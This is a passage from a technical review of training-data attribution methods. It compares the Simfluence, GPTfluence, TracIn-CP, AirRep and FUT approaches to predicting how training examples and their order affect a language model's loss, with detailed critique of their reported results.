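The paper's abstract reports double the rank correlation of existing methods and 75% lower error "across several tasks, models, and training methods". Those figures fit the COPA comparison well, but Guu and colleagues ran TracIn-CP on only one model with one tuning method because of its storage requirements. TracIn-CP needs a gradient for every example at every checkpoint, and a full gradient of a model this size contains 3 billion numbers, compared with about 600,000 with IA3.

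Simfluence-Linear's errors are still large in absolute terms. Its mean squared error of 0.819 corresponds to a root-mean-square error of about 0.9. On an RTE question, a model that gives "Yes" and "No" equal probability has a loss of about 0.69, and a model that is certain of the correct answer has a loss of 0, so an error of 0.9 is larger than the gap between them. Many of the individual predictions were probably closer than this, however, because squaring gives extra weight to the worst misses.

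TracIn-CP also had help that no real forecast could have. Because its formula ignores the step sizes of optimisers such as Adam, its predicted trajectories often had a reasonable shape but the wrong scale. Guu and colleagues therefore multiplied them by the factor $\sigma$ that minimises

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \left( \sigma \hat{L}_t(z) - L_t(z) \right)^2$$

where the hat marks a predicted loss. Finding $\sigma$ requires the true losses of the held-out run, and Simfluence received no such correction.

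The rescaling also gives a rough idea of how large the true losses were. Setting $\sigma = 0$ would forecast a loss of zero at every step, and the best $\sigma$ can't do worse than that. So the true losses on COPA must have had an average square of at least 5.87, which corresponds to a loss of about 2.4. The same conversion puts Simfluence-Linear's error at about 1.2, roughly half that.

Even so, rescaling does not fully correct for the optimiser. Guu and colleagues state that the wrong scale did not affect TracIn-CP's rank correlations. That would be true if every predicted loss were wrong by the same factor, but the optimiser changes the size of each step, and an additive simulator adds its predicted steps to the true starting loss. Suppose two test questions start at losses of 3 and 2, and TracIn-CP predicts drops of 0.3 and 0.1, giving final losses of 2.7 and 1.9. If the real drops are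 six times as large, the final losses are 1.2 and 1.4, so the ranking reverses. Rescaling the predicted final losses can't correct the ranking, because multiplying both by the same positive number keeps their order. TracIn-CP's low correlations may therefore come partly from steps of the wrong size.

TracIn-CP would probably have been a much stronger competitor to Simfluence if it had accounted for the optimiser. Pruthi and colleagues had noted that their formula should change for optimisers such as Adam. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) adapted a related gradient method to AdamW and compared its scores with the true effect of leaving an example out of one training step. The correction raised the rank correlation from 0.372 to 0.734 on GPT-2 at the highest learning rate they tried, and from 0.330 to 0.665 on Llama 3.2 1B at the lowest.

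TracIn-CP did about as well with ten checkpoints as with every step of all 20 fitting runs. Simfluence-Additive, which learns from recorded losses, did much better, with rank correlations of 0.786 on COPA and 0.543 on RTE. Both methods are additive, and Guu and colleagues attribute the whole gap between them to errors in the losses that TracIn-CP estimates from gradients.

### Weaker results with full tuning

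The remaining experiments compare Simfluence-Linear with its two reduced versions. In the table, "Add." stands for the additive version, "Mult." for the multiplicative one and "Linear" for the full model. The number after ± is the standard deviation over the ten held-out runs.

| Task, model and tuning | Error: Add. | Error: Mult. | Error: Linear | Rank corr.: Add. | Rank corr.: Mult. | Rank corr.: Linear |
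|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA, T0, IA3 | 2.506 | 1.557 | 1.503 ± 0.494 | 0.786 | 0.763 | 0.886 ± 0.033 |
| RTE, T0, IA3 | 3.096 | 5.818 | 0.819 ± 1.222 | 0.543 | 0.599 | 0.887 ± 0.080 |
| COPA, T0, full | 0.296 | 1.582 | 0.272 ± 0.425 | 0.278 | 0.629 | 0.628 ± 0.065 |
| RTE, T0, full | 7.385 | 6.818 | 6.709 ± 14.756 | 0.451 | 0.609 | 0.813 ± 0.116 |
| COPA, T5-LMA, full | 0.801 | 0.240 | 0.175 ± 0.113 | 0.368 | 0.672 | 0.565 ± 0.085 |
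| RTE, T5-LMA, full | 14.531 | 2.866 | 2.290 ± 2.575 | 0.122 | 0.086 | 0.399 ± 0.266 |
| Winogrande, T5-LMA, full | 7.060 | 1.496 | 0.910 ± 0.104 | 0.256 | 0.339 | 0.383 ± 0.151 |

Simfluence-Linear's rank correlation was almost 0.89 on both tasks with IA3. It fell to between 0.628 and 0.813 for fully tuned T0, and to between 0.383 and 0.565 for fully tuned T5-LMA. Guu and colleagues leave these differences to further research. Too little data might explain the result on Winogrande, where the simulator had the fewest logged steps per parameter. But the correlation for T5-LMA on RTE was hardly better, even though the simulator had more than twice as many steps per parameter there. Chai and colleagues later fitted Simfluence to instruction-tuning runs of the Pythia models and report average rank correlations of 0.737 to 0.880, higher than those for T5-LMA.

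Which runs look easy to predict depends on the measure. COPA on T5-LMA has the lowest error in the table, 0.175, but a rank correlation of only 0.565. COPA with IA3 has an error more than eight times as large and a correlation of 0.886. This could happen if the test losses were so close together in the first case that small errors changed their order, and far enough apart in the second that larger errors mostly did not. Guu and colleagues do not report the spread of the true losses, which would be needed to check this. They also do not give the number of test examples, so it is hard to tell how precise any one correlation is.

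The squared error for fully tuned T0 on RTE averages 6.709 over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 14.756. Squared errors can't be negative, so a spread that wide means the simulator predicted a small number of runs very badly. The ten errors add up to 67, and their squares add up to about 2,400, based on the standard deviation. The sum of the squares can't exceed the largest error times the sum of the errors, so the largest error is at least 2,400 / 67, or about 36. The other nine then average at most 3.5. On most runs the simulator was much more accurate than its mean error suggests, but a developer about to start a new run would not know whether the simulator would predict it badly.

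Runaway predictions are a plausible cause. A simulated run multiplies the current loss by a new $\alpha$ at every step, and if $\alpha$ averages 1.05 over 64 steps, the loss grows about 23-fold. The fit minimises one-step errors, and an $\alpha$ that is 0.05 too high adds little to them. Alternatively, the real run may have diverged and the simulator failed to predict this. The published averages are consistent with both explanations.

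Predictions were not always less accurate for longer runs. The Winogrande runs had six times as many steps as the others, yet Simfluence-Linear's error on them was 0.910, with a standard deviation of only 0.104. None of the ten simulations can have drifted very far, even though each built on its own earlier predictions for 384 steps. The simulator was much worse at predicting which test questions would end with the highest losses.

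### Additive and multiplicative effects

Simfluence-Linear had the lowest mean error in all seven settings and the highest rank correlation in five. Its advantage was largest for RTE with IA3, where its error was about a quarter of the additive version's and a seventh of the multiplicative version's. For fully tuned T0, its error on both tasks was less than 10% lower than that of the better of those two versions.

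On COPA with T5-LMA, the multiplicative version ranked test questions better than the full model, scoring 0.672 against 0.565. If the ten runs are treated as independent, that gap is nearly three times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The full model can reproduce the multiplicative one exactly by setting every additive influence to 0, so without a penalty its one-step error on the fitting data could never be higher. It can still rank questions worse on held-out runs because its extra parameters can also fit noise, and because each question's simulator is fitted separately, without optimizing the ranking. The full model did have the lower error in this setting, 0.175 against 0.240.

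Guu and colleagues suggest that additive influence may dominate in some tasks and multiplicative influence in others, because neither reduced version won in every setting, but the evidence for this is thin. The additive version had the lower mean error in only two settings, COPA with fully tuned T0 and RTE with IA3, and in both a single bad run of the multiplicative version seems to have decided the comparison. On COPA, the multiplicative version's errors average 1.582 with a standard deviation of 4.274. By the same arithmetic as before, its worst run had an error of about 12 or higher, and the other nine averaged between roughly 0.2 and 0.4, close to the additive version's mean of 0.296. On RTE, its worst run had an error of at least 37, and the other nine averaged at most 2.3, below the additive version's mean of 3.096.

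The multiplicative version therefore looks better in most settings, but this does not prove that examples change the loss by a fixed proportion. An additive simulator subtracts the same amount each time an example returns, so over four passes it tends to predict too small a drop early on and too large a drop later, and its predicted loss may fall below zero. With $\alpha$ below 1, a multiplicative simulator's predicted loss levels off as it approaches zero, and its earlier errors shrink. It could score better for these reasons alone, even if it got the effects of individual examples wrong.

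### New shuffles of familiar examples

The held-out runs used new selections of training examples, but in practice the simulator had already been fitted on every one of those examples and on every test question. There are about $2 \times 10^{27}$ ways to choose 64 examples from 100, so a held-out run would almost never repeat a selection from the fitting runs. All the selections came from the same pool, though, and an example had a 36% chance of being left out of any one run. The chance that all 20 fitting runs left it out was about one in a billion. Any two runs on the small tasks also shared about 41 of their 64 examples.

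Because of this overlap, a developer could average a test question's loss curves over the 20 fitting runs and predict that average for every new run, without looking at the curriculum. If some questions always end with a high loss and others with a low one, this forecast would rank them well. Simfluence-Linear can produce a similar forecast by giving every training example the same two parameters, which makes it predict the same curve for every run. Guu and colleagues don't compare their simulator with this average or with the persistence baseline. The correlation of 0.886 could therefore come partly from what the simulator learned about the training examples and partly from what it learned about which test questions are hard.

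The best evidence that the simulator learned about individual training examples comes from plots of single trajectories, where its predictions follow many of the sharp rises and falls in the true loss. Each run shuffled its examples differently, so the spikes came at different steps, and averaging 20 runs would have smoothed most of them out. Predicting a spike at the right step therefore requires information about the batch that caused it. However, the plots show only a handful of test examples, and the paper doesn't separately score the timing of the spikes.

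The results provide even less evidence of how well Simfluence predicts the effects of order, since no two runs used the same 64 examples in different orders. Simfluence-Additive, which predicts the same final loss for any order of the same examples, still reached a rank correlation of 0.786 with IA3 on COPA. The full model's correlation was 0.1 higher. Part of that gain may come from modeling repetition better, since each selected example appeared four times and later appearances usually have less effect.

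All the curricula were also random shuffles. None put the easy examples first, trained on one kind of example before another, or reversed an earlier run. The test therefore measured interpolation among random orders, but developers would often want predictions for very different orders. Suppose an RTE run had 32 examples with the answer "Yes" and 32 with the answer "No". If the developer put all the "Yes" examples first, the model would train on eight batches in a row with the same answer. A random shuffle would put all the "Yes" examples first about once in $10^{18}$ tries. The loss on a "No" question might climb well above anything in the logs, and the simulator would have to extend its fitted lines into a range where it had no data.

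An experiment with blocked orders in *A helps B while B hurts A* (2026) suggests that this caution is justified, although it tested a different predictor, a map of how sources of instruction-tuning data help or hurt one another. For each pair of sources, the paper trained a model on one source and then the other, and repeated the run with the same examples but the sources in the opposite order. The map did not generally predict which order would be better or by how much. With three runs per order, the experiment could reliably detect only accuracy differences of about 2 percentage points or more, but for five pairs the measurements were precise enough to rule out the predicted effect.

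## GPTfluence: predicting effects from the text of the examples

Guu and colleagues suggested that a featurised simulator, which computes $A_i$ and $B_i$ from the texts of the examples, might need fewer logs than Simfluence-Linear and generalise better. Chai and colleagues built such a simulator, GPTfluence, and presented it at EMNLP 2024.

GPTfluence uses a text encoder, a small language model that turns a text into a fixed-length list of numbers called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings tend to get similar embeddings. Let $e_i$ be the embedding of training example $i$ and $e_z$ the embedding of test example $z$. The simulator then computes

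$$A_i = \langle W^\top e_i,\; U^\top e_z \rangle, \qquad B_i = \langle W'^\top e_i,\; U'^\top e_z \rangle$$

where the four matrices $W$, $U$, $W'$ and $U'$ are learned from run logs. The angle brackets stand for an inner product, which multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. Suppose $W$ turns a training example's embedding into (0.5, 0.2) and $U$ turns a test question's into (0.4, 0.3). Then $A_i$ is 0.26. For a second test question, which $U$ turns into (0.4, 0.1), the same training example has an $A_i$ of 0.22. A batch of four such examples would multiply the first question's loss by 1.04 and the second's by 0.88. One simulator can therefore serve every test question, whereas Simfluence needs a separate fit for each.

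The prediction for each step can also use more than one past loss:

$$L_t(z) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \alpha_j(c_t)\, L_{t-j}(z) + \beta(c_t)$$

Here $n$ is the number of past losses, and the loss $j$ steps back has its own $\alpha_j$, with its own pair of matrices. As before, $\alpha_j$ and $\beta$ are sums over the examples in the batch. In their main experiments Chai and colleagues set $n$ to 1, which gives the same equation as Simfluence, except that the influences are computed from text. They point out that if the encoder returned only an example's index, GPTfluence would reduce to Simfluence.

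Most experiments use MiniLM-L6-v2, a compact relative of BERT, as the encoder. Chai and colleagues kept it frozen to preserve its general knowledge of language and trained only the layers on top, which have 11.4 million parameters. They also tried encoders from Pythia, the family of models whose training they were simulating. MiniLM generally gave better predictions, and a larger Pythia encoder was not always better than a smaller one.

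### GPTDynamics

Chai and colleagues logged 352 training runs of Pythia models to fit and test the simulator. The models came in six sizes, from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The logs were released as a dataset called GPTDynamics, which covers five tasks. Three involve classification: RTE, SST-2 (whether a sentence from a film review is positive) and BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage). The other two involve generating text: WebNLG (turning structured facts into sentences) and WMT-16 (translating between German and English).

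For the two writing tasks, the logs also contain BLEU and ROUGE-L scores, which compare the model's output with a reference answer. BLEU measures how many short word sequences the output and the reference have in common, on a scale from 0 to 100. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order, here on a scale from 0 to 1. A simulator can predict these scores, which gradient methods such as TracIn-CP can't do.

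About half the runs were ordinary fine-tuning of the 410-million-parameter model on one task at a time. Each task had 32 runs of 96 steps, and each run used 128 examples from a pool of 200. The remaining runs, which Chai and colleagues call instruction tuning, trained models of all six sizes on a mixture of tasks with written instructions, including news summarisation as a sixth task. Each of these runs used 768 examples and lasted 288 steps, or 192 for the two largest models. For both kinds, the simulator was trained on 25 runs, validated on two and tested on five.

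### Accuracy on familiar examples

In the main tests, the held-out runs used new selections from the same pool of examples, as in the Simfluence experiments. The table gives averages over the five tasks.

| Runs | Error: TracIn-CP | Error: Simfluence | Error: GPTfluence | Rank corr.: TracIn-CP | Rank corr.: Simfluence | Rank corr.: GPTfluence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning, 410M | 0.413 | 0.770 | 0.093 | 0.421 | 0.779 | 0.860 |
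| Instruction tuning, 1B | 0.840 | 0.537 | 0.055 | 0.451 | 0.737 | 0.900 |
| Instruction tuning, 2.8B | 2.342 | 0.933 | 0.066 | 0.707 | 0.880 | 0.981 |
| Fine-tuning, 410M | not reported | 0.026 | 0.015 | not reported | 0.931 | 0.933 |

In instruction tuning, GPTfluence's mean squared error was roughly a tenth of Simfluence's. Its advantage was much smaller in fine-tuning, where its error was 42% lower overall and the two simulators' rank correlations differed by at most 0.005 on any task. On RTE, Simfluence had the lower error, 0.035 against 0.036.

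The amount of data per parameter probably explains some of this difference. With 200 examples in the pool, Simfluence has 400 parameters for each test question, and 25 fine-tuning runs supply 2,400 logged steps, or six per parameter. In instruction tuning, the pool has about 1,200 examples across six tasks, which leaves three steps per parameter for the 410M model and two for the larger ones. GPTfluence shares its parameters across all examples, so a larger pool hurts its accuracy less. The BLEU results follow the same pattern, and Chai and colleagues give a similar explanation for them. For the 410M model, GPTfluence's average squared error on BLEU was 8.41 in instruction tuning, against 27.81 for Simfluence. In fine-tuning the two were nearly tied, at 37.12 and 37.72, and Simfluence had the lower mean absolute error.

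A squared error of 37 corresponds to a typical miss of about six BLEU points. Some of that error is unavoidable because Chai and colleagues generated the outputs by random sampling, though at a low temperature, which strongly favors the most likely words. A slightly different choice of words can change a single sentence's BLEU score considerably, even if the model has not changed.

Measuring the losses only at every tenth step, and using each measurement for the neighbouring steps too, reduced the time needed to collect GPTfluence's logs by almost 90%. GPTfluence became less accurate, but its error remained comparable to Simfluence's and its rank correlation was still higher. That one measurement could stand in for ten steps suggests that the losses changed slowly.

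### Small updates and persistent rankings

The learning rates in GPTDynamics were very low. For fine-tuning, Chai and colleagues used $5 \times 10^{-7}$ on four tasks and $10^{-6}$ on WebNLG. For instruction tuning, they used $5 \times 10^{-7}$ on the three smallest models and $2 \times 10^{-7}$ on the 410M and 1B models. They used a higher rate, $10^{-5}$, only for the 2.8B model, which they trained with LoRA, a method that freezes the original parameters and trains small matrices added to them. In *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a language model about the size of Pythia-410M at $2 \times 10^{-5}$, which is 40 to 100 times the rates Chai and colleagues used for that Pythia model on most tasks.

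At each step, Adam typically moves a parameter by no more than about the learning rate. If the rate falls steadily from $5 \times 10^{-7}$ to zero over 96 steps, a parameter can move by about $2.4 \times 10^{-5}$ over the whole run. A single step at the rate used by Sun and colleagues could move it nearly as far.

The results for the gradient methods also suggest that the models changed little. TracIn-CP adds up gradient products over many checkpoints, while Grad-Dot uses only the finished model. If gradients had changed much during training, the two methods should often have ranked the test questions differently. Chai and colleagues report both methods for 15 combinations of task and model size. In all 15, the two methods' rank correlations differ in magnitude by at most 0.005, though in one case they have opposite signs.

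On translation, the ties between these two methods already suggested that the test examples kept their initial ranking. Every method had a rank correlation of at least 0.963 at every model size, except Simfluence on the 1B model, which reached 0.925. TracIn-CP and Grad-Dot scored this well without learning from the losses in earlier runs. With the 2.8B model, TracIn-CP and GPTfluence had the same squared error, 0.001, and the same mean absolute error, 0.020. The translation losses probably barely moved, so any forecast close to the starting losses would have scored well. WebNLG is similar, with correlations of 0.836 to 0.978 for TracIn-CP. These two tasks make up two fifths of every average in the table.

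Simfluence's errors on translation also cast doubt on how well Chai and colleagues fitted it. With batches of eight, Simfluence can reproduce the persistence baseline exactly by setting every $A_i$ to 1/8 and every $B_i$ to 0. If the losses barely moved, this would have given an error of about 0.001 with the 2.8B model, but the reported error is 0.063. On the 1B model, Simfluence's error was 0.171, while TracIn-CP had 0.012 and Grad-Dot 0.013. Guu and colleagues solved for the best parameters in one calculation. Chai and colleagues list optimiser settings for their fine-tuning version, including early stopping, so they fitted it gradually, and a gradual fit can stop before it reaches the best solution. Part of GPTfluence's tenfold advantage in instruction tuning may therefore come from comparing it with a poorly fitted Simfluence.

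The classification tasks are better evidence for GPTfluence because the methods' results differ much more there. On BoolQ with the 2.8B model, the rank correlation was 0.184 for TracIn-CP, 0.681 for Simfluence and 0.963 for GPTfluence. GPTfluence learned something from the logs that the gradients did not provide. But as with Simfluence, some of its accuracy may come from learning which test questions are hard.

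### Looking back more than one step

Chai and colleagues tested whether more past losses would help by setting $n$ to 1, 2, 3, 5 and 10. The caption of their results describes the runs as instruction tuning, but the values for $n = 1$ are identical to those in the fine-tuning tables.

Using ten past losses instead of one left the squared error on RTE at 0.036 but raised the rank correlation from 0.746 to 0.785. Nothing improved overall on WebNLG, where the correlation fell from 0.985 to 0.983 for loss and from 0.80 to 0.74 for BLEU. The gain on RTE is small compared with the variation between the five test runs, whose correlations had a standard deviation of about 0.09. A gain in all five runs would still be meaningful, but the paper reports only the averages and spreads.

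The version with $n = 10$ may also have started with more information. The paper describes the simulator as forecasting each value from the previous $n$ observations. If this version received ten true losses at the start, it had to predict only 86 of the 96 steps and already had information about which way each loss was moving. That alone could explain a slightly better ranking. Either way, a few more past losses do not seem to supply much of the information the simulator lacks about the model's state.

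### New training and test examples

The detailed results, in an appendix, are much less encouraging than the paper's abstract, which describes "robust generalization capabilities to unseen training data". Chai and colleagues tested new training examples with familiar test questions, familiar training examples with new test questions, and new training examples with new test questions. Each cell below gives the squared error, then the rank correlation. The column for familiar data repeats the main results for the 410M model.

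| Runs and task | All familiar | New training examples | New test examples | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, RTE | 0.036; 0.746 | 0.346; 0.913 | 0.351; −0.024 | 0.984; −0.048 |
| Fine-tuning, WebNLG | 0.011; 0.985 | 1.251; 0.892 | 0.403; 0.123 | 0.886; 0.190 |
| Instruction tuning, RTE | 0.220; 0.644 | 0.781; −0.082 | 1.137; −0.011 | 1.110; −0.047 |
| Instruction tuning, WebNLG | 0.002; 0.994 | 2.398; 0.358 | 22.627; 0.247 | 2.708; 0.072 |

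The evidence for generalisation is strongest for fine-tuning with new training examples, where the rank correlations are around 0.9. This case is also the most useful in practice, since a developer often has a fixed set of test questions and wants to know what new data would do. However, the error was about ten times as large as with familiar examples on RTE, and more than a hundred times as large on WebNLG. The correlation on RTE was nevertheless higher with unfamiliar training examples than with familiar ones. If the ranking depended mainly on the effects of individual training examples, unfamiliar ones should have made it worse. The ranking more likely reflects what the simulator had learned about the test questions.

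GPTfluence's ranking failed almost completely on new test questions. On RTE the correlation was about zero, no better than a random ranking. The simulator received the true starting loss of each question, so on tasks where the initial ranking persists, it could have done well by predicting no change. In instruction tuning on WebNLG, TracIn-CP, an older gradient method, had a rank correlation of 0.836 and a squared error of 0.050. It has no parameters fitted to particular examples, so it should do about as well on new ones. GPTfluence's best results on new examples in the same setting were a correlation of 0.358 and an error of 2.398. TracIn-CP would probably have been the better choice for unfamiliar texts in that setting, although Chai and colleagues did not make this comparison.

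Small errors in $\alpha$, which compound from step to step as they do in Simfluence, could explain the collapse. Suppose two test questions have constant losses of 2.0 and 1.9. If the simulator computes an $\alpha$ of 0.995 for the first and 1.005 for the second, with $\beta$ at 0, it predicts losses of 1.24 and 3.07 after 96 steps. An error of half a per cent per step has reversed their order. Fitting the simulator to the logs can correct such errors for familiar questions. For a new question, $\alpha$ depends on an embedding that the simulator has never used, and the equation does not set $\alpha$ to 1 by default.

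The error of 22.627 in the table supports this explanation. Its standard deviation is 203.637, about nine times the mean. A spread that wide requires at least 82 values if none can be negative, so the figures must describe individual predicted trajectories rather than the five test runs. By the arithmetic used earlier for Simfluence, at least one trajectory had a mean squared error of about 1,800, so its predictions were typically off by more than 40. A model that chose among Pythia's roughly 50,000 tokens at random would have a loss of about 11, so the predicted loss for that trajectory must have diverged. The longer runs may also explain why predictions were worse for instruction tuning than for fine-tuning. An $\alpha$ of 1.01 multiplies the loss by 2.6 over 96 steps but by almost 18 over 288.

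Another likely cause is that GPTfluence learned from very few different texts. In fine-tuning, the pool for each task contained 200 training examples, and MiniLM's embeddings have 384 dimensions. A linear map can assign any values to those 200 examples if their embeddings are linearly independent. The learned projections could then give each familiar example its own arbitrary influence, as Simfluence does, without finding a rule that carries over to new texts. This would fit the near-identical rank correlations of the two simulators in fine-tuning.

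More texts might help, but the instruction-tuning results don't show it. The pool there was about six times larger, yet the predictions for new training examples were worse. The conditions may have been harder, since the new data in those results is labelled "OOD" (out-of-distribution), meaning it differs in kind from the simulator's own training data. In the fine-tuning results, the new data is labelled only "unseen".

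Predictions of BLEU and ROUGE-L also became worse. In fine-tuning on WebNLG, new training examples lowered the correlation for BLEU from 0.80 to 0.51, and new training and test examples together lowered it to 0.15. The squared error for ROUGE-L hardly changed, rising from 0.007 to at most 0.010, while the correlation fell from 0.765 to 0.168. When a score varies little, predictions can have a small error and still give an almost useless ranking. In the main text, Chai and colleagues call the generalisation to new training examples "mostly satisfactory" and note that it works better than generalisation to new test examples. That description is fair for the fine-tuning correlations but not for the instruction-tuning results.

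### Cost and mislabelled examples

Chai and colleagues report that GPTfluence, once fitted, takes 0.2 seconds per sample, compared with 0.1 seconds for Simfluence and 153 seconds for TracIn-CP. Simfluence used 16 arithmetic operations, GPTfluence used about 5 million, and TracIn-CP, which has to run the language model itself, used about 11 trillion.

These figures exclude the training runs that produce the logs. A developer who wanted a simulator for a new model would first have to train that model about 27 times, including the validation runs, and record its results on every test question during each run. TracIn-CP can use the checkpoints from a single run, so it would take less computation overall for a handful of questions. GPTfluence would save computation only after many simulations. Chai and colleagues describe this dependence on logs as a basic limitation, and say that the computation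 needed for repeated runs kept them from testing models with 13 billion parameters or more.

Chai and colleagues also used GPTfluence to look for training examples with wrong labels. In this kind of test, each method ranks the training examples by how suspicious their influence looks, and a person checks them from the top of the list. They report that GPTfluence found the errors more efficiently than the methods they compared it with, and that its advantage was largest when only a small fraction of the data had been checked, which is usually all people have time for. The result is also some evidence that the influences carry information about individual examples, which the rank correlations could not establish. However, finding wrong labels requires much less than predicting a run, because a method only has to put bad examples near the top of a list and can do that even if its predicted losses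 are far off.

### Later work with learned embeddings

There is little sign that other researchers have reused GPTDynamics. In February 2025, Baidu's *GPTDynamics* page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, had one like and no discussions. A survey, *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), describes GPTfluence in an appendix, among methods outside the field's three core techniques. *LoRIF* (2026), which develops a gradient method for large datasets, groups Simfluence with datamodels and notes that such methods answer different questions, need different records of training or are very hard to scale.

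The idea of learning text embeddings for attribution has fared better than the simulator itself. Sun and colleagues trained an encoder called AirRep to predict how a set of training examples affects the loss on a test example. They updated the encoder's weights, which Chai and colleagues had kept frozen, and used far more data. They fine-tuned a model with half a billion parameters on each of 10,000 subsets of 1,000 examples and measured the final losses. AirRep learned from these to predict which of two subsets would give the lower loss on a test example. It represents a subset as a weighted sum of its examples' embeddings, with more weight on the examples most relevant to the test example, so an example's contribution depends on what else is in the subset.

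Sun and colleagues also chose a measure that persistent rankings of test examples can't inflate. They trained on 100 random subsets. For each test example, they computed the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses across the subsets, then averaged over test examples. A forecast that ignored the training data would give the same prediction for all 100 subsets and get no credit. On four datasets whose evaluation data they had kept out of AirRep's training, AirRep's average correlation was 0.26, compared with 0.18 for the best gradient method and 0.08 for the same encoder before training.

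AirRep's correlation of 0.26 and GPTfluence's 0.98 measure different things, so they cannot be compared directly. GPTfluence's correlation is across test questions within one run, and differences in difficulty account for much of it. AirRep's is across training sets for one test question, which isolates the effect of the data. Randomness in training also limits how high such a correlation can go. Chai and colleagues do not report a correlation across training sets for GPTfluence, so it is unclear how much of its accuracy on familiar data would remain by that measure.

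AirRep's greater generality required substantial computation. When Sun and colleagues retrained it from scratch with just enough data to match a gradient method with embeddings of similar size, the two methods' total computing time was equal at about 475,000 processed examples, after 5.6 hours on a graphics processor. Beyond that point AirRep was much faster. An encoder trained on the results of the half-billion-parameter model also worked for models of up to 7 billion parameters, so a developer might not have to repeat the training runs for every new model. Chai and colleagues fitted a separate GPTfluence simulator for each model size, so they have no comparable result.

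Other researchers have trained predictors on labels from existing attribution methods instead of on the results of training runs. In *Influcoder*, Kachler, Sileo and Denis (2026) trained a small encoder to reproduce the gradient-based influence rankings of a model with 4 billion parameters. The encoder scored examples 35 times faster than computing gradient-based influence on that model. In a search for toxic training examples, it scored 0.646 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.659 for the gradient method LESS and 0.544 for an untrained encoder. But its performance dropped significantly on kinds of data it had not seen in training, and Kachler and colleagues recommend gradient methods when the data could come from anywhere. *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (2025) applies the same approach to image generators, with labels from a method that estimates an image's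 influence through unlearning.

None of these encoders predicts a loss trajectory or takes the order of the data as input. AirRep treats its training examples as a set, much as a datamodel does, and Influcoder scores each example separately using gradients from a single checkpoint. They can compare datasets or find influential examples, but their output is the same whether the developer trains on example A or example B first.

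Yang and colleagues doubt that a network could learn the effect of data order from past runs. They considered a network that would predict the trained model's parameters from the data order, but rejected it because there would be too few pairs of orders and outcomes to learn from. GPTfluence partly avoids this problem by predicting one loss at a time, which turns 25 fine-tuning runs into 2,400 steps for each test question. Those steps still come from only 25 orders, all random shuffles.

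## Estimating a reordered run from the checkpoints of one run

Yang and colleagues' method, FUT, requires training a model only once, with no logs from other runs. They save the model's parameters after every batch, then estimate what the parameters would have been if the batches had come in a different order. FUT produces a full set of parameters, so a developer can load them into the model and measure the loss on any test question, even one written after training ended.

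To illustrate the calculation, suppose a model has one parameter, which starts at 0 and is trained by plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1. Example A has a starting gradient of 1 and a curvature of 1, meaning that its gradient falls by 1 for each unit that the parameter falls. Example B has a starting gradient of 2 and a curvature of 3. Training on A first moves the parameter to −0.1. This lowers B's gradient to 1.7, so training on B next moves the parameter to −0.27. In the opposite order, the parameter moves to −0.2 and then to −0.28.

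Suppose the developer has recorded only the run with A first. Both orders start from the same point, so FUT can compute B's gradient there and move to −0.2. The next step needs A's gradient at −0.2, but the recorded checkpoint after one step is at −0.1, where A's gradient is 0.9. The reordered run is 0.1 lower and A's curvature is 1, so FUT subtracts 0.1 from the gradient and lands on −0.28. This answer is exact because the curvatures in this example are constant. In a real network the curvatures change, so the correction becomes less accurate as the two runs move apart.

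For Adam, FUT applies the same correction to the optimiser's whole update. Let $\theta_t$ be the recorded parameters after $t$ batches, $\gamma_t$ the estimated parameters under the new order, and $B_{l_t}$ the next batch in that order. If $\Gamma(\theta, B)$ is Adam's update for batch $B$ at parameters $\theta$, the recursion is

$$\gamma_{t+1} = \gamma_t - \eta\left[\Gamma(\theta_t, B_{l_t}) + (\gamma_t - \theta_t)\,\nabla\Gamma(\theta_t, B_{l_t})\right], \qquad \gamma_0 = \theta_0$$

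The bracket is a first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a known point with a straight line. A second version, FUT++, adds a term proportional to $(\gamma_t - \theta_t)^2$. Taylor's formula gives that term a weight of one half, but Yang and colleagues use an unspecified constant.

### Shortcuts for a large model

The full curvature of a model with 636 million parameters would be a matrix with about $4 \times 10^{17}$ entries. FUT replaces it with one number per parameter. This number is the change in a batch's gradient for that parameter between two neighbouring checkpoints, divided by the change in the parameter. In the one-parameter model this gives the right curvature. With many parameters, though, a gradient also changes because the other parameters have moved. If a parameter moved by 0.001 while the others changed its gradient by 0.1, the quotient would be 100,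 and the correction would be far too large. This may be one reason Yang and colleagues clip the estimated parameters to a fixed range.

Adam's running averages cause a more basic problem. According to the paper's appendix, FUT takes them from the recorded run, even though a new order would have produced different ones. With fixed gradients, the simplified Adam from earlier gives the first of two examples a total weight of 0.19 and the second 0.10. If the recorded run used example A and then example B, swapping them should swap their weights. But in the new order, FUT gives B 0.10 at the first step, and at the second it gives A 0.10 for its own step and another 0.09 from the recorded average. These totals are the same as in the recorded run, so FUT would predict that the swap changes nothing.

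The same cancellation occurs for any number of batches in this simplified case. Full Adam also corrects for its averages starting at zero and divides by the average of squared gradients, which would restore some dependence on order. Even so, the shortcut removes much of the effect that Sweeney proved dominant at small learning rates.

Storing the updates requires another approximation. With 256 batches, there are 65,536 pairs of a checkpoint and a batch, and storing one full-size update for each pair at four bytes per number would take about 167 terabytes. Yang and colleagues therefore use random projection, multiplying each matrix of updates by a random matrix to shorten every row to between 8 and 300 numbers. They later use a pseudoinverse to restore the rows to their original length.

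The theorem Yang and colleagues cite guarantees that shortening the rows roughly preserves the distances between them, but not that anyone can recover the original rows. A row of 2,048 numbers, the model's hidden size, keeps on average only about 15% (300/2,048) of its squared length after it is shortened to 300 numbers and expanded again. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that projection may add noise, but they do not measure how much.

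### The cost of one recorded run

FUT computes a gradient for every batch at every checkpoint, which makes $T^2$ gradients for $T$ batches, while an ordinary run computes $T$. Preparing FUT therefore takes about as much gradient computation as $T$ training runs, although the method is meant to avoid retraining. Estimating a single order on demand would need only the batch and checkpoint pairs in that order, but this would still take at least as many gradients as training in that order.

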